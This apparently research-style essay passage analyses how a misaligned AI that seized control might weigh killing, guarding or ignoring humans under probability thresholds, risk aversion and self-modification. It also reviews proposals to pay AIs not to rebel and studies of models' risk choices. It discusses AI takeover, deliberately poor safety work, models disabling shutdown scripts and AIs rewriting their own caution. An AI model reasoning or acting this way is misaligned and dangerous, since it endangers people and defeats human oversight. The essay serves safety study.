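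When the AI compares killing with ignoring, it treats the two dangers as one state, because either would destroy an AI that ignored people and neither would harm an AI that had killed them. Their combined chance is 1.5 in a million, which is above the threshold, so killing is better. When it compares ignoring with guarding, it treats the dangers as separate states, because guarding works against only one of them. Each is below the threshold, so ignoring is better because it uses no resources. Guarding is better than killing, because the only danger it leaves is the rival, which is too unlikely to count. The AI therefore prefers killing to ignoring, ignoring to guarding, and guarding to killing.

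The AI could break this circle by comparing all three options at once. The dangers would then be separate, and it would ignore people. But if it lost the option of guarding them, which it never intended to use, the dangers would merge and it would kill people.

Pruss considers an agent that discounts unlikely possibilities only until their probabilities add up to the threshold, and objects that it has no rule for where to start. An agent that uses tail discounting starts with the most extreme outcomes. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a probability equal to the threshold at each end, and maximizes expected utility over the rest. Dividing the possibilities more finely makes no difference, because the agent adds up their probabilities from each end. In the improved-weapon example, the chance that the AI loses at least a tenth of its resources is still 1.5 in a million,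 so it stays alert. Kosonen finds that tail discounting also avoids the circular preferences, though a money pump can still exploit an agent that uses it.

Tail discounting may still not make the AI ignore the threat from humans. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything for other reasons, such as an attack by aliens. After it cuts off the worst millionth of the probability, it still counts almost all of that chance, and killing people would reduce the chance it counts by a full one in a billion. According to a summary of Kosonen's work on the far future, she finds the same effect for human extinction, which tail discounting does not ignore if better and worse outcomes are both likely enough.

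In this example, the probability itself is moderate and only the difference in probability is tiny. Tarsney argues that most real cases are like this. One vote, for example, slightly changes a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. People who dislike fanaticism will probably want to ignore such small differences too, but he proves that no rule can always do so without violating some very plausible principle.

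Suppose an AI has two million equally likely futures, and someone offers it a trade that adds one galaxy in every future but removes two million galaxies from one of them. The AI treats the one-in-two-million chance of that loss as zero, so it accepts. For the same reason, it accepts a similar trade with the loss in a second future, then a third, until it has made one such trade for each future. After two million trades, every future has gained two million galaxies and lost two million. The AI is back where it began, even though it preferred each position to the one before.

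Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some arguments for fanaticism cause trouble only for the less plausible alternatives to it, and that fanatics face the other problems too. He seems right about splitting a threat by method, which tail discounting handles well, but he is less convincing about time. None of these versions settles whether the AI should judge risk over one year or a billion years. That choice matters much less for an ordinary maximizer that adds up its losses, because each year's risk keeps its full weight.

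### Just above and just below the line

Suppose the AI could gain a billion galaxies and faces two separate threats to all of them, with chances of 1.01 and 0.99 in a million. It would give up as many as 1,010 galaxies to remove the first threat but nothing to remove the second. If the threats came from people on two different planets and the AI had a safe way to kill them, it might exterminate the first population and ignore the second.

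An ordinary maximizer also stops taking precautions at some point, but near that point its choice hardly matters, because the precaution uses about as many resources as it saves. With an arbitrary threshold, the AI can go from giving a risk enormous weight to ignoring it because its estimate has changed by 2%. It could soften the jump by giving partial weight to probabilities in some range, such as between one in ten million and one in a million. Someone would still have to choose where that range begins and ends, and in a large enough universe even a small partial weight would determine the AI's choice.

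Monton's view that thresholds are subjective is fairly easy to accept when a person is deciding about their own life, but less so when billions of people depend on an AI's threshold. Raising the threshold would make the AI ignore more of the dangers that people pose to it, but also more of the dangers that its own plans pose to people.

### Whether the estimate is low enough

All this assumes that the AI believes the threat's probability is below one in a million. It might calculate a chance of one in a billion and still doubt the calculation. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains how to account for such doubt, using the example of a roulette wheel that has a 50% chance of being fair and a 50% chance of always landing on black. A fair wheel lands on red about 47% of the time, so the overall chance of red is about 24%.

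Suppose the AI's model gives people a one-in-a-billion chance of interfering, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is badly wrong. If it is wrong, people have a 1% chance of succeeding. This adds one in 100,000 to the estimate, ten thousand times the model's figure and well above the threshold. The AI would have to be more than 99.99% sure of its model to bring the total down to one in a million.

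The AI seems unlikely to be that confident while people still have advanced chips, working laboratories and the knowledge to build another AI. A threshold would therefore do little to protect them early in a takeover, when a rival would be most dangerous to the AI. The AI would generally act against them just as an ordinary maximizer would. If the risk of attacking was below the threshold, it would ignore that risk and be even less restrained.

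The threshold could help once the AI had taken control. If guarding people reduced the threat from one in 100,000 to one in ten million, the AI would treat the remaining threat as zero. An ordinary maximizer that could attack safely would still want to remove it. The AI with a threshold would see no further safety in killing people, so even a slight regard for them would be enough to spare them if it outweighed the value of the resources they used. This would make it less dangerous than the resource maximizer, but only if the total threat over all future years stayed below the threshold.

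### Tarsney's alternative

Tarsney has proposed a way for agents to ignore the most extreme possibilities without a fixed threshold, based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, says the principle that agents should prefer the dominant option is fairly uncontroversial, even among people who reject other parts of standard decision theory.

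By itself, the principle seldom decides between a sure gain and a gamble, because the sure gain is more likely to reach low levels of value and the gamble is more likely to reach high ones. But it can favor the gamble when the agent is also uncertain about value that its choice can't affect. Suppose the agent can have one unit for certain or a 50% chance of four, and the value it can't affect is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. The sure unit gives it a 50.2% chance of a total of at least 500, while the gamble gives it a 50.3% chance. The gamble does at least as well for every other target except a total of 2, which only the sure unit guarantees. That exception disappears if the value the agent can't affect has no sharp limits and its extremes become unlikely slowly enough.

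With enough background uncertainty of this kind, the option with the higher expected value dominates, and an agent must choose it whatever its attitude to risk. But for any given amount of uncertainty, some long shots are too extreme to dominate, and the agent may refuse them. Tarsney gives a rough test for when a gamble dominates a sure gain s, provided the gamble has the higher expected value. A chance p of an enormous gain dominates s when p is greater than s divided by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the background value.

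Let V again be everything the AI could gain. Not guarding people saves it 10⁻¹² × V for certain, while guarding them removes a threat with a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The test favours guarding if the spread is more than about a thousandth of V. If the spread is only a millionth of V, the AI may ignore any threat less likely than one in a million, including this one. Unlike a fixed threshold, this one depends on how much the AI gives up to take the precaution. An AI that could remove the threat by giving up almost nothing would have to take a much smaller probability seriously.

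An AI might not have the right kind of uncertainty. Tarsney was thinking mainly of people who care about everyone's welfare, including that of past generations and any distant civilizations, and who know very little about how much welfare there has been. A resource maximizer cares only about what it controls. It may be very unsure how many galaxies it will reach, but this isn't background uncertainty, because it will reach none if people shut it down. The AI with the red car has even less background uncertainty, because it cares only about that one car.

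Even when the AI is allowed to ignore a threat, it doesn't have to. Where dominance doesn't settle the choice, an AI that killed everyone over a one-in-a-billion chance would be no less rational than one that left them alone. Where it does, the AI also has to take the dangers of attacking seriously. With a spread of more than about a tenth of V, it would have to reject the risky attack in the table, which the AI with a threshold preferred. For an AI with no regard for people, a safe attack that also freed the Earth's resources would still be better in every respect.

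## AI systems trained to avoid risk or to be easily satisfied

The discussion so far has taken an agent's goals and decision rules as given, but developers have some influence over both. Several researchers want to use that influence to produce AIs that would rather take a small, safe reward than fight for an enormous one. They mostly have in mind AIs that have not yet taken control. But if such an AI took control anyway, its caution would also affect how it treated the remaining people.

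### Cooperation or conflict

In 2008, the researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to acquire resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered how dangerous such drives would be in an AI that might defeat humanity but could not count on it. This AI has to compare cooperating with people against attacking them, allowing for the chance that the attack fails. Write C for the utility of cooperating, S for the utility of a successful attack and F for the utility of a failed one. The AI attacks if its chance of success, p, is high enough that

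p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Shulman concluded that AIs in this position are less threatening than very powerful ones because they are less likely to win and have less motive to fight. People could weaken the motive further by building AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

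Suppose an AI's utility is 1 − exp(−x), where x is the number of units of resources it holds. People offer it 3 units for certain. It could instead try to seize a billion units, but it gets nothing if it fails. Three units have a utility of 0.95 and a billion units have a utility of almost exactly 1, so the AI makes the attempt only if its chance of success is above 95%. An AI with linear utility makes the attempt if its chance is above three in a billion. The table gives the results for other offers.

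| Sure payment | Chance of success at which the risk-averse AI fights | Chance of success at which the linear AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 9.5% | One in ten billion |
| 1 unit | 63% | One in a billion |
| 3 units | 95% | Three in a billion |
| 10 units | 99.995% | Ten in a billion |

These figures assume that the AI trusts people to pay. If it thinks there is only a 60% chance of receiving the 3 units, it fights when its chance of success is above 57%.

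In a later conference abstract, Shulman argued that AIs with a wide range of goals would be averse to risking their resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. An AI that values every galaxy equally is presumably one of the exceptions. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill said that if the world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars and that kind of AI has a 50% chance of seizing it, people would have to offer the AI more than $500 trillion. He thought a deal could still work if the AI's chance of success were extremely low, such as one in a billion billion. On his figures, that chance is worth a tenth of a cent. A one-in-a-billion chance is worth $1 million, the same amount he suggested as a reward for an AI that could show it was misaligned, meaning that its goals were not the ones its developers intended.

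MacAskill also compared AIs with the citizens of rich democracies, who seldom rebel. These citizens have much to lose and little to gain from rebelling, and they can be fairly sure of keeping what they have if they don't.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, turns this into a detailed proposal. Developers would train an AI to follow, at least roughly, the utility function

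u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is its wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly it satiates. This is the same curve as in the example above. Economists say that it has constant absolute risk aversion, because an agent with this function makes the same choice about a given gamble however rich it is.

Thornley and MacAskill mostly use an α of 0.01. Suppose an AI with this α thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and a human promise to pay it has only a 51% chance of being kept. An offer of about $394, or about ten cents a day when spread over time, is then enough to prevent the rebellion, even if success would bring the AI the whole universe. For an AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse, the price rises to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for a superintelligence's work. Developers could therefore miss their target for risk aversion by a wide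 margin and still afford a deal.

The same payments could also persuade an AI to put honest effort into safety work. Suppose that completing a safety task would reduce an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. The risk-averse AI would want $1.99 in return, while a linear AI would want almost 2% of the universe and so has a strong reason to do the task badly on purpose.

Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because an AI that cared almost entirely about certainty would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

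In a related proposal published by Redwood Research, Alex Mallen suggests that developers satisfy an AI's unintended wants when this is easy. An AI might want a high score for each task, for example, and developers could give it one without changing the version of the AI that they use. Mallen compares such wants to hunger. Hunger may lead someone to steal food, but it doesn't make them a bad person, and most societies try to let people eat without stealing. If developers keep an AI's wants satisfied unless they catch it doing something dangerous, it has less to gain by deceiving them. It may also put more effort into work that they can't easily check.

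Mallen would have developers give the AI real choices to find out how much to offer it. They would look for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wants most. An AI that wanted nothing else would then rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99% of the probability it assigned to developers continuing to pay. If it thought that probability was 90%, it would rebel only if its chance of success was above about 89%.

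Mallen tried an early version on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. In two conversations, he offered it either a $50 donation to charity or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of this kind. It reluctantly chose an option in one conversation and refused to choose in the other. The summary of its reasoning suggested that it regarded such preferences as undesirable, so Mallen was unsure whether to believe the denial. Two conversations are little evidence about the model, but they illustrate how hard it may be to find out what an AI wants by asking it.

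Mallen lists three ways his plan could fail even if developers correctly identify which of an AI's wants are easy to satisfy. The AI might also have an ambition that is hard to satisfy, it might be very confident that a rebellion would succeed, or it might not believe that developers will satisfy the easy ones. The first problem could make his plan backfire. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the wish for high scores leaves the wish for power with most of the influence over what the AI does. Mallen also worries that an AI could overestimate its chances and rebel too early, since current models often attempt more than they can reliably complete.

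Both proposals have the acknowledged limit that they would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. Thornley and MacAskill hope that weaker AIs, which could be paid, would help people make stronger ones safe. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that paying weaker AIs might remove the warning of a failed rebellion, so that the first AI to rebel would be one nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI could sell people evidence of its own misalignment, which would warn them without the damage of a rebellion.

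An AI that rebels as soon as its chance of success passes 95% will probably not spare people out of caution. It starts with almost a 5% chance of losing, nearly fifty million times greater than one in a billion. If killing people early cut that chance by even one percentage point, this would give the AI a far stronger motive to kill them than any threat that might remain after its victory would.

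### Once the AI has something to lose

Suppose the risk-averse AI has won and holds its billion units. It estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that people will take everything back. Like the bounded AI in the earlier example, it is almost fully satisfied with 21 units. It would therefore give up the rest to remove the threat, while the linear AI would give up only one unit.

Risk aversion protects people before an AI takeover but endangers them afterwards. When it had nothing, the linear AI would have fought with a three-in-a-billion chance of winning, while the risk-averse AI would have needed a 95% chance. Once in control, the linear AI would give up fairly little to remove a one-in-a-billion threat, while the risk-averse AI would give up almost anything.

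People would also have lost their means of making a deal. Three more units are worth nothing to an AI that already has a billion, so people could only offer to make themselves less dangerous.

The AI would not necessarily kill humans, because an attack has risks of its own. It hardly cares how many resources it uses, so it picks the option with the smallest chance of total loss. With the figures in the resource maximizer's table, it would guard people if it had only the risky attack available, and kill them if it had the safe one.

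Thornley and MacAskill discuss a similar problem with an AI that cares only about human welfare. If such an AI were risk-averse, it might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a perhaps tiny risk of something even worse for humanity. Forethought's proposal therefore warns companies against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare. Thornley and MacAskill would rather pair risk aversion with a goal of following instructions within limits, since the AI would then treat disobedience as the disaster to avoid.

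They also argue that a risk-averse AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. Such an AI will obey a human instruction that roughly doubles the risk of catastrophe if it is more than 50% sure that it would receive and use its pay even in a catastrophe. If it is more than 90% sure, it will accept a tenfold increase. But when the risk is already tiny, an instruction can easily multiply it by a thousand, and the AI would have to be more than 99.9% sure to obey.

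This argument gives people some hope if it is extended to an AI in control. If the AI hid 30 of its units where nobody could ever reach them, losing all the rest would lower its utility by only about 10⁻¹³. A one-in-a-billion chance of that loss lowers its expected utility by about 10⁻²², so even a very slight regard for people would be enough to save them. The AI could also easily spare 30 units out of a billion. But the most likely threat is a rival AI, which might be able to find the hidden units.

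A risk-averse AI dislikes unpredictability, which could give it a further reason to rebel. Suppose it wants paperclips to exist, including ones it doesn't make itself. While people are in charge, anything it does could affect paperclip production in ways it cannot foresee. Taking over would make the future more predictable. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this reason to rebel is extremely small and that slightly higher pay would outweigh it. After a takeover, however, people no longer pay the AI but are still a source of unpredictability. An extremely small reason to kill them could then be enough if nothing weighed against it.

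### Could training make an AI hold back?

A lazy AI, unlike a risk-averse one, would not bother to remove a one-in-a-billion threat itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it might still be unsafe. A very lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant would probably do so and let the servant do everything. A lazy superintelligence could likewise build an AI that was not lazy, and that AI might take tiny threats very seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training could make an AI lazy in more than a superficial way.

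Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people who do little are always easy to satisfy. When someone claims to have no great ambitions, they ask whether that person would use a friendly genie to wipe out malaria, if the genie could be trusted and would list every side effect in advance. Many large changes are unattractive only because they take so much work, and a superintelligence could make them with very little. Laziness protects people only if the AI is content to ignore them. Keeping watch over people might even be more tiresome than killing them, since it takes some effort every year and killing them takes effort only once.

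Yudkowsky and Soares expect commercial pressure to work against laziness too. Penalizing an AI for working too hard would make it less useful, so they guess that no company would do it. Risk aversion may be easier to sell. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but funds get them to take more risks with the fund's money by designing their bonuses carefully. Thornley and MacAskill think developers could do the same with risk-averse AIs.

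The two sides disagree about what training is likely to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares think that holding back makes a mind more complicated. Thornley and MacAskill think a risk-averse AI would be only slightly more complex than a risk-neutral one, because the two could want the same thing and differ only in the shape of their utility curves. They also expect risk aversion to be quick to teach. In one experiment they cite, a single pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as cautious. This shows that training can easily change a model's choices in a test, but Yudkowsky and Soares already expect such surface changes. Neither side has a measure of simplicity that would settle whether the change goes deeper.

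Some critics of the maximizer picture argue that training will seldom produce a fanatic. Developers switch off or retrain an AI that harms people, and the more harm it does, the more likely they are to notice. An AI would be deleted whether it killed a hundred people or a million. Killing everyone might benefit the AI, but if it learns by trial and error, it would have to try killing smaller numbers of people before discovering this. A rule against killing more than a certain number of people is also simpler than a rule against killing unless the AI can kill all eight billion.

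A fanatical AI would also be bad at its job. If asked for an attractive colour for a shop front, it might spend a year finding a shade 2% better than the one another AI suggested after a few days. If its owners wanted to switch it from making red paint to blue, it would have to fight them to protect its goal, while a less single-minded AI would accept the change and be upgraded.

This argument is plausible for an AI that improves slowly among people who can stop it. It is weaker for an AI that can plan, because such an AI can foresee what it would gain by killing everyone without first committing smaller crimes. The argument also doesn't show that an AI would ignore a threat to something it valued. Training can punish an AI for attacking its owners, but the AI never sees in training what happens after a successful takeover.

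### How language models choose between gambles

Researchers can test these ideas to a limited extent on today's language models. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models expressed preferences about uncertain outcomes that fit expected utility better than smaller models' preferences did. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) examined how models choose between a sure payment and a bet.

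In their basic test, Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a fixed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked each question fifty times and estimated the fixed amount at which each model switched away from the bet. An agent that maximizes the expected number of tokens values the bet at 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Because the fixed amounts were in whole tokens, 9.49 counts as perfect risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more consistent because they simply calculate the expected value.

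Ge and Zhang (2026) report a similar result in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Models trained to reason step by step tend to choose rationally, and their choices depend little on how the gamble is described or the order of the options. Ordinary conversational models are less rational and more affected by both. Comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

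If a model carried this habit into decisions about power, it would resemble the linear AI that fights at three in a billion. But the habit does not hold even for larger sums of money. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the stakes from $10 to $10 million, all four of the leading models they tested became more cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the smallest bets at about 10% less than their expected value and the largest at about 24% less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the discount grew from nothing to about 8%. In a related test, most of the nine models also became more cautious about at least one bet when told that their tokens would have consequences, such as more computer chips for the model or money for a person.

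Some of the most stable answers came from stories in which a bad result set off a definite disaster, such as a bridge closure or a bank seizure. Models that chose caution in these stories kept doing so however the researchers reworded them. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models treated the point at which disaster struck as a limit they must never cross. An AI that treated its own loss of control the same way, even when the chance of it was tiny, would be a danger to people whatever its attitude to ordinary bets. The experiments do not show whether any model would treat such a small chance this way, since every bet had even odds.

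Researchers have also tried to train models to be risk-averse, and Thornley took part in both of the main studies. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on gambles with small prizes and tested them on gambles with astronomically large ones. Developers would face a similar gap, because they can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. The main model, Qwen3-8B, at first chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", in about 2% of the cases with astronomical prizes.

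| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Adding a fixed signal to the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on worked answers | About 70% |

The effect carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. That is impressive for such simple training. But even the best-trained versions failed to choose the safe option about 30% of the time, and the researchers say the result is not yet consistent enough to rely on.

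In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote short "constitutions" describing a character. In these, an AI states, for example, that the value it places on extra money and computing power falls steeply as it gets more. They put the constitution in the instructions of one copy of a model and trained a second copy to respond as the first did. They did this with two Qwen models and two Gemma models, without using the test's menu of numbered bets in training.

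All four models followed the constitution well when given its text. After training, the Gemma models did almost as well without the text, but the Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. However, when the questions took a different form, the best-trained Qwen models made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard test. The Gemma models had no such advantage, and the larger one was too cautious on every question designed to check whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

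An earlier study, *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found that further training could move a model towards a chosen attitude to risk, but that instructions and examples in the prompt could not. Dhoot and colleagues' models responded well to written instructions. The results may differ because of the models used or because of how fully the instructions described the character.

As a side effect, the training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This might lead an AI to give less weight to threats in the distant future, but it could also make the AI less useful for long projects.

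Other experiments bear on limited goals and self-protection. In the BioBlue tests of 2025, language models had to keep quantities close to a target over many steps. Some managed this at first but later began to increase a quantity without limit, as if more were always better. Palisade Research reported the same year that some models had disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task, and that the wording of their instructions affected how often this happened. In those tests, the shutdown was imminent and the model could prevent it by editing a file. Neither set of experiments shows what a model would do about a remote threat, or what harm it would do to remove one.

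No published test appears to measure how a language model treats a single danger with a probability near one in a billion. Mikaelson and colleagues recommend studying very unlikely extremes but leave that to later research. The sample question that Dhoot and colleagues print uses probabilities between 14% and 86%. The closest test is probably the St Petersburg game, which researchers have given to language models. Its rarest outcomes have probabilities far below one in a billion, but the amount a model would pay to play the whole game does not show how it weighs any one of them.

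The missing test matters because the instructions in these experiments may conflict about tiny chances of loss. One of Dhoot and colleagues' constitutions describes an AI that is "risk-averse, not timid" and would not pass up a clearly good bet to avoid a tiny chance of loss. The constitutions also give the AI Thornley and MacAskill's formula, with an α of 0.01. In the sample question, the AI has $70,000, and the formula implies that it should be willing to pay almost $68,000 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it all. An AI that maximized its expected wealth would pay less than a hundredth of a cent.

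With only $100 at stake, an AI following the formula would also pay far less than a cent, so the words and the formula agree. They give different answers when the possible loss is more than about $2,000, and an AI in control of the world would have far more than that to lose. If it followed the words, it might leave people alone, but if it followed the formula, it would give up nearly everything to be safe from them.

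## An AI that can revise its own way of deciding

Developers might train an AI to be cautious, but after a takeover nobody could stop it from rewriting its own software. It might remove the ceiling on its utility, drop its probability threshold or adopt a new way of deciding. Its choice would depend on the standard it used to judge the changes.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent would normally use its present goals to judge a change to its way of deciding. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain the reasoning with an AI that makes paperclips and is considering making thumbtacks instead. Since it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would probably keep the old one.

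The same reasoning applies to a ceiling on utility. The AI whose utility is 1 − exp(−x/s) and which holds resources of 50s has no evident reason to remove its ceiling. Its utility is about 2 × 10⁻²² below the maximum, so by its present standard no change to itself could gain it more than that. Removing the ceiling could lose it nearly all its utility, because a successor with linear utility would stake all 50s on a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize more than a billion times larger. The present AI values that gamble at no more than a billionth.

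But a linear AI has no evident reason to adopt one. If it adopted the bounded AI's formula, its successor would give up more than half of its 50s to escape a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, but by the linear AI's present standard, escaping that risk is worth only a billionth of its resources. This kind of reflection doesn't make an AI more or less moderate.

### Ceilings that might not last

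A bound might be only a habit, not part of what the AI values. Suppose training has taught an AI to choose the safe option, but it still values every unit of resources equally. It takes 3 units for certain rather than a 50% chance of a billion. When it examines this habit, it sees that the choice gives up almost 500 million units in expectation, so it has a reason, given its own goal, to drop the habit.

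An observer might then wrongly conclude that the AI had abandoned its goal. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar mistake, in which an AI that seems to want some result may discover that it can alter its memory of its progress, and do that instead. They say that people were wrong about such an AI's goal, which was always the number in memory. Similarly, an AI that deleted its caution would never have had bounded utility, even if it had behaved as though it did. Tests might not reveal this, because a habit of caution and bounded utility can produce the same choices until the AI is free to change itself.

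A bound can also cover some of the AI's goals and not others. Suppose its total utility is

1 − exp(−x/s) + 10⁻¹⁵ × x/s

The last term represents a weak desire for unlimited resources. Once the AI has 50s of resources, another s adds about eight million times as much utility through this term as through the bounded goal. The AI would even risk everything for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁵ × s, since that chance adds 10 to its expected utility and everything it now has is worth about 1. To reach this conclusion through reflection, the AI would only have to work out what its goals, including the unlimited one, already implied. It would not have to remove any bound.

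### Selling safety a billionth at a time

Unlike a goal, a threshold is part of how the AI makes decisions. Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals but improve their reasoning, since better reasoning helps with almost any goal. An AI would therefore have reason to drop its threshold if it found that the threshold was wasting its resources.

Suppose a resource-maximizing AI ignores any risk below 10⁻⁸. A trader offers it a gram of iron if it will accept a 10⁻⁹ chance of losing everything. The AI counts the danger as zero and takes the iron. The danger passes, and the trader makes the same offer again. After a hundred million trades, the AI has collected a hundred tonnes of iron, and the chance that it would have lost everything along the way is

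1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

The AI has given up nearly ten percent of its prospects in exchange for some scrap metal. An ordinary maximizer would have required at least a billionth of everything it owned for each trade.

This doesn't require a trader. An AI guarding people could save a gram of metal each time it skipped an inspection, and each skipped inspection might add a billionth to the risk.

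Like the AI that ran a million risky experiments, this one could avoid the loss by judging the whole series as one decision, since 9.5% is far above its threshold. But more elaborate arguments show that looking ahead this way is not always enough.

### Kosonen's money pumps

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a strict standard for this kind of criticism. The agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing from the start what choices it would face. Kosonen's *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024) argues that agents who ignore tiny probabilities fail in this way.

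Her main argument concerns a principle called Independence. If an agent prefers one option to another, it should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, provided that it gets the same thing otherwise. The AI with a threshold of 10⁻⁸ violates this principle. It prefers a 1% chance of a thousand galaxies, worth ten in expectation, to one galaxy for certain. But suppose it gets its chosen option only if an event with a probability of one in ten million occurs. The first option then gives it a 10⁻⁹ chance of a thousand galaxies, which it ignores, while the second gives it a 10⁻⁷ chance of one galaxy, which it counts, so it now prefers the second.

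A trader can exploit this reversal in four steps.

1. The AI holds a ticket that has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. The ticket is worth 10,000 stars to it.
2. The trader announces that if the ticket wins, the AI may swap the galaxy for a 1% chance of a thousand galaxies.
3. The AI knows that it would accept the swap. Its ticket is therefore really a one-in-a-billion chance of a thousand galaxies, which it values at nothing.
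4. The trader offers to cancel the swap for 1,000 stars, payable now. The AI pays, because this makes the ticket worth 10,000 stars again.

The AI could have kept the original ticket and declined the swap. Instead, it has given up 1,000 stars to stop itself from making a choice it would have liked at the time.

An AI with different preferences could have kept the same ticket for free. One possible defence is that this AI never really had that option, because it was bound to accept the swap. But being bound to accept it is the fault the argument is meant to expose.

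Another money pump exploits the jump at the threshold. To this AI, a 10⁻⁸ chance of a billion galaxies is worth ten galaxies, while any smaller chance is worth nothing. It would give up nine galaxies to raise its chance from just below the threshold to the threshold, even if the increase was only 10⁻¹⁴. An ordinary maximizer would give up at most a hundred-thousandth of a galaxy for the same increase. This case is less damaging, since the AI does get a slightly higher chance in return.

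### Holding to a plan

The AI could defend itself against the ticket trader by deciding now to decline the swap, and then declining it even though it would prefer to accept when the time came. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It works well enough with the ticket, since the AI only has to settle for one guaranteed galaxy.

Resolute choice has worse results when the AI faces a loss. Suppose there is a one-in-ten-million chance that people will secretly restart a laboratory capable of building a rival AI. If they do, the AI can use up a tonne of metal to make the laboratory harmless, or ignore it and run a 5% risk of losing everything. Viewed from today, a plan to ignore the laboratory carries a 5 × 10⁻⁹ risk of losing everything. That is below the threshold, so the AI prefers the plan that saves metal.

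If people then restart the laboratory, the danger is 5% and the AI wants to act. A resolute AI would stick to its plan and leave the laboratory alone. It would accept a serious risk of losing the universe to save a tonne of metal, because the danger had looked negligible when it made the plan. The argument works even if the risk is just under one half and the saving is a single gram. An AI that was not resolute would still give up a few resources today for a device to stop it from interfering with the laboratory later.

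The AI could instead ignore its own future choices and take whatever looks best at each step. It would then keep the ticket for free, but it could easily end up taking the gambles that its threshold was supposed to prevent. Suppose its threshold is just under 1%. It bets a cent on a 1% chance of $10. If it wins, it bets the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, then the $10,000 on a 1% chance of $10 million, and so on. By the fifth bet, it has in effect bet a cent on a one-in-ten-billion chance of $10 trillion, a gamble it will almost certainly lose.

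Or the AI could refuse to pay for any plan that it could follow for free. A trader can get around this rule by starting the AI with the worthless version of the ticket and offering two replacements, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of a galaxy. One costs 1,000 stars and comes with the tempting swap. The other costs 2,000 stars and has no swap. The AI buys the second, although it could have bought the first and declined the swap. This wastes 1,000 stars without breaking the rule, because the AI could not have had that chance for free. A stricter rule against overpaying would prevent this only if the two tickets had exactly the same chance of winning, and the trader could make the chances slightly different.

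Kosonen concludes that the money pump for Independence undermines the plausibility of ignoring small probabilities, and that much of her argument extends to other views that violate Independence. This gives the AI a reason to change its rule, but it would not necessarily become an ordinary maximizer. By the AI's present standard, an ordinary maximizer would waste resources on dangers too unlikely to count. The AI would most prefer a successor that chooses a single plan now for the whole future and applies the threshold only once.

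That successor would refuse the hundred million trades and would also add up the threat from humans over all future years. It would ignore people only if that total stayed below its threshold, but in that case it might leave them alone even after they restarted the laboratory.

### Savage's axioms and bounded utility

Unbounded utility is also hard to reconcile with consistent preferences. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms for rational preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts. An agent that satisfies them behaves as if it assigned probabilities to those facts and maximized expected utility. The axioms also imply that its utility is bounded.

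Roughly, this is because they cover acts with infinitely many possible results and give every act a finite value. If utility has no limit, it is always possible to construct a St Petersburg game, which has no finite expected utility. The game also conflicts with the idea that a small enough chance of anything should not change a clear preference. Suppose the AI prefers two galaxies to one. It should still prefer two galaxies to one galaxy plus a small enough chance of playing the game. But the first ten billion tosses of the game alone are worth ten billion units, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing them is worth ten units. For any smaller chance, the AI can count more tosses, so no chance is small enough to leave the preference unchanged.

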